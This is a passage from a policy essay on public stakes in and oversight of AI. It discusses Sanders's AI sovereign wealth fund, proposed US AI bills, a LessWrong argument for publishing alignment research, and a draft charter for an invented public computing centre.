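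*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that a 5 per cent yearly payment would give everyone in the country more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the money is supposed to come from company dividends, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms do not yet make a profit.

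A seven-member commission would cast the public's votes, and its rules offer good protections against drift. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. One seat would be for public safety or national security, but national security is not among the goals the commission would have to pursue.

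The appointments are a weaker point, because a party that led both chambers would write the candidate lists for all seven seats. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats and the speaker of the House those for the other three. But no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

The bill's more serious problem, for anyone worried about a race, is that the commission may not use its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates "the competitive conduct of such companies". This is sensible antitrust law, since a shareholder with half of every AI company could otherwise fix prices. But an agreement among the leading labs to slow down would also coordinate their conduct, and it is the step best supported by the race models. If the commission asked only one lab to be more careful, that lab's rivals could pull ahead. The commission could probably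 vote for the same safety test at each company separately, though lawyers would dispute whether the bill allows this.

The fund would also give voters a reason to want AI companies to grow quickly, because their yearly payments would depend on that growth. Sanders hopes the public would use its votes to slow AI down, but the two aims could conflict as soon as a safety vote threatened the payments. Reason magazine objects instead to too much government control, arguing that the commission amounts to a new regulator on top of a seizure of property.

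Trump and Altman also favour public equity, but neither has described a public veto. Trump spoke of a "partnership with the American public", and his administration had already taken a 10 per cent stake in the chip maker Intel, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*. Altman told Sanders in a meeting that he too wanted the public to own part of the AI companies, but that he could not support 50 per cent. Sanders, by contrast, told reporters he wanted the public to be able "to stand up and say no". A small stake without that power could leave the public worse protected than no stake, because the government would profit from the companies it was supposed to regulate.

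In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, proposing a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

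*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. That would cover much of what others call AGI. If the bill applies to the state, it would therefore rule out the goal of a state frontier project.

The summary leaves unclear whether the ban applies to the government. It forbids any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, but "entity" might. If the ban covered only companies, the government could still build a technology forbidden to everyone else as too dangerous. Congress could remove the doubt by naming federal agencies in the text.

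By early December, members of Congress had put forward three more proposals, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, a civilian body, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much else they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
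- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

None of the three proposals was law. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to the common speed limit in Gan's model, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

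The government could instead pay only for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that states should publish their alignment methods and tightly control the methods that make models more powerful. If the United States found a better way to detect when a model is being deceptive and published it, China's models would become safer too, and the United States would keep its lead in capability.

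The essay also notes that many proposals to pause AI cover private labs but not state programmes. It predicts that no agency will publish its methods voluntarily, so legislatures would have to require publication, and an independent body would have to decide which methods counted as alignment.

The essay raises the obvious objection that the two kinds of research overlap. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. The essay replies that tests, monitoring tools and methods for examining a model's inner workings add little capability, and that researchers could remove sensitive details from the rest. This is reasonable for tests, but the essay goes too far when it concludes that states have no strategic reason for secrecy. A method that makes AI obedient has military value because a general will not rely on a weapon that ignores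 orders.

An institute that did only alignment research would be hard to turn into a frontier project, because it would own few chips. But it would not provide the public with an AI service, and a leader who wanted obedient machines rather than safe ones could also use its methods.

### Would a limited public option be too weak?

Supporters of a more ambitious public lab can object that a capability limit defeats the lab's purpose. The lab's best engineers would leave for companies to work on stronger models. A ministry that needed frontier abilities would still have to buy them from a private lab on that lab's terms. Sitaraman and Pascal think the government needs to build and test frontier models to do useful safety research. A weak public lab might also make a state frontier project more likely, since officials in a crisis would ignore the lab and start something new in secret.

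Defenders of the limit can reply that the public's power over frontier labs comes mostly from law. The White House kept two companies' models off the market in June 2026 without having a better model of its own. If the law gives them access, public staff can also study a frontier model they didn't train. Evaluators inside the companies would see more than any rival lab could.

This reply does not address the point about bargaining over frontier abilities. For testing, it holds only if the lab has legal access to the models, and even then a lab that has never trained a large model may miss things the model's builders would know. A legislature that limits its own lab should therefore give it a right of access at the same time. Without that right, the lab may be a valuable library for its users, but its supporters should not promise that it will act as a counterweight.

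### A draft charter

The following charter is for Lakeside, the invented centre. Each of its five clauses corresponds to one of the five routes to drift, and the percentages are starting points for argument.

> 1. The Centre may receive no more than 10 per cent of its yearly income from defence and intelligence agencies. It may not accept money whose conditions conflict with its civilian purpose.

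This clause blocks the first route, in which a director wins a bigger budget on security grounds. In Lakeside's third year, the defence department paid to double the number of chips. Under the clause, if the centre's civilian income was $100 million and the department offered another $100 million, the centre could accept only about $11 million. The drawback is that civilian users would also lose the extra time that the larger machine gave them. The legislature would have to find civilian money or accept a smaller centre.

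> 2. A civilian board owns the machines and appoints the director. Users elect a third of the board. No agency that makes weapons or gathers intelligence may run the Centre, and no agency may take its staff or equipment without paying a published price.

The second clause would stop a host agency that also has a weapons mission from moving chips from science to weapons by an internal decision. Schneier and colleagues want public participation in the governance of public AI, and elected users would provide some of it. These users would also be the first to notice missing machines.

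> 3. At least 80 per cent of the Centre's computing work is for civilian users outside government. Every customer uses the same queue and safety tests. The Centre publishes each group's share and waiting time every quarter, including a total for classified work.

Security customers could then buy a service but not set its requirements. A department that wanted faster access or weaker tests would have to go elsewhere, and any exception would show up in the quarterly figures even if the job was secret.

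> 4. No training run may use more than a quarter of the Centre's yearly computing, or more than a tenth of the computing used to train the largest known private model. In its annual report, the Centre measures itself by the people it serves.

This clause is meant to keep a public laboratory from chasing the frontier. In the earlier example, the laboratory needed 20 per cent of its computing to match the best private model in the first year and 40 per cent in the second. The limit of a tenth would have stopped the attempt at once. If companies had kept the size of their runs secret, the limit of a quarter of the laboratory's computing would still have stopped it in the second year.

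> 5. Emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the legislature renews them in a recorded vote, and users then get back the time they lost. Any two board members may halt a training run. Amendments to this charter take effect one year after they pass.

The last clause is for crises. Thirty days would have been long enough for the American restrictions of June 2026, which ended within the month. At Lakeside, the legislature rewrote the centre's purpose in a single vote after a rival country unveiled a strong model. A year's delay would have kept the old board in charge while legislators found out whether the rival's model was as dangerous as it first seemed.

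A frightened legislature could repeal the delay along with everything else, because one ordinary law can undo another. Founders who want stronger protection have to give people or institutions outside the legislature a claim on the machines. They could sign long contracts with universities and hospitals, which the state would have to pay to break. Or they could place the centre under a treaty like CERN's, which no single government can amend.
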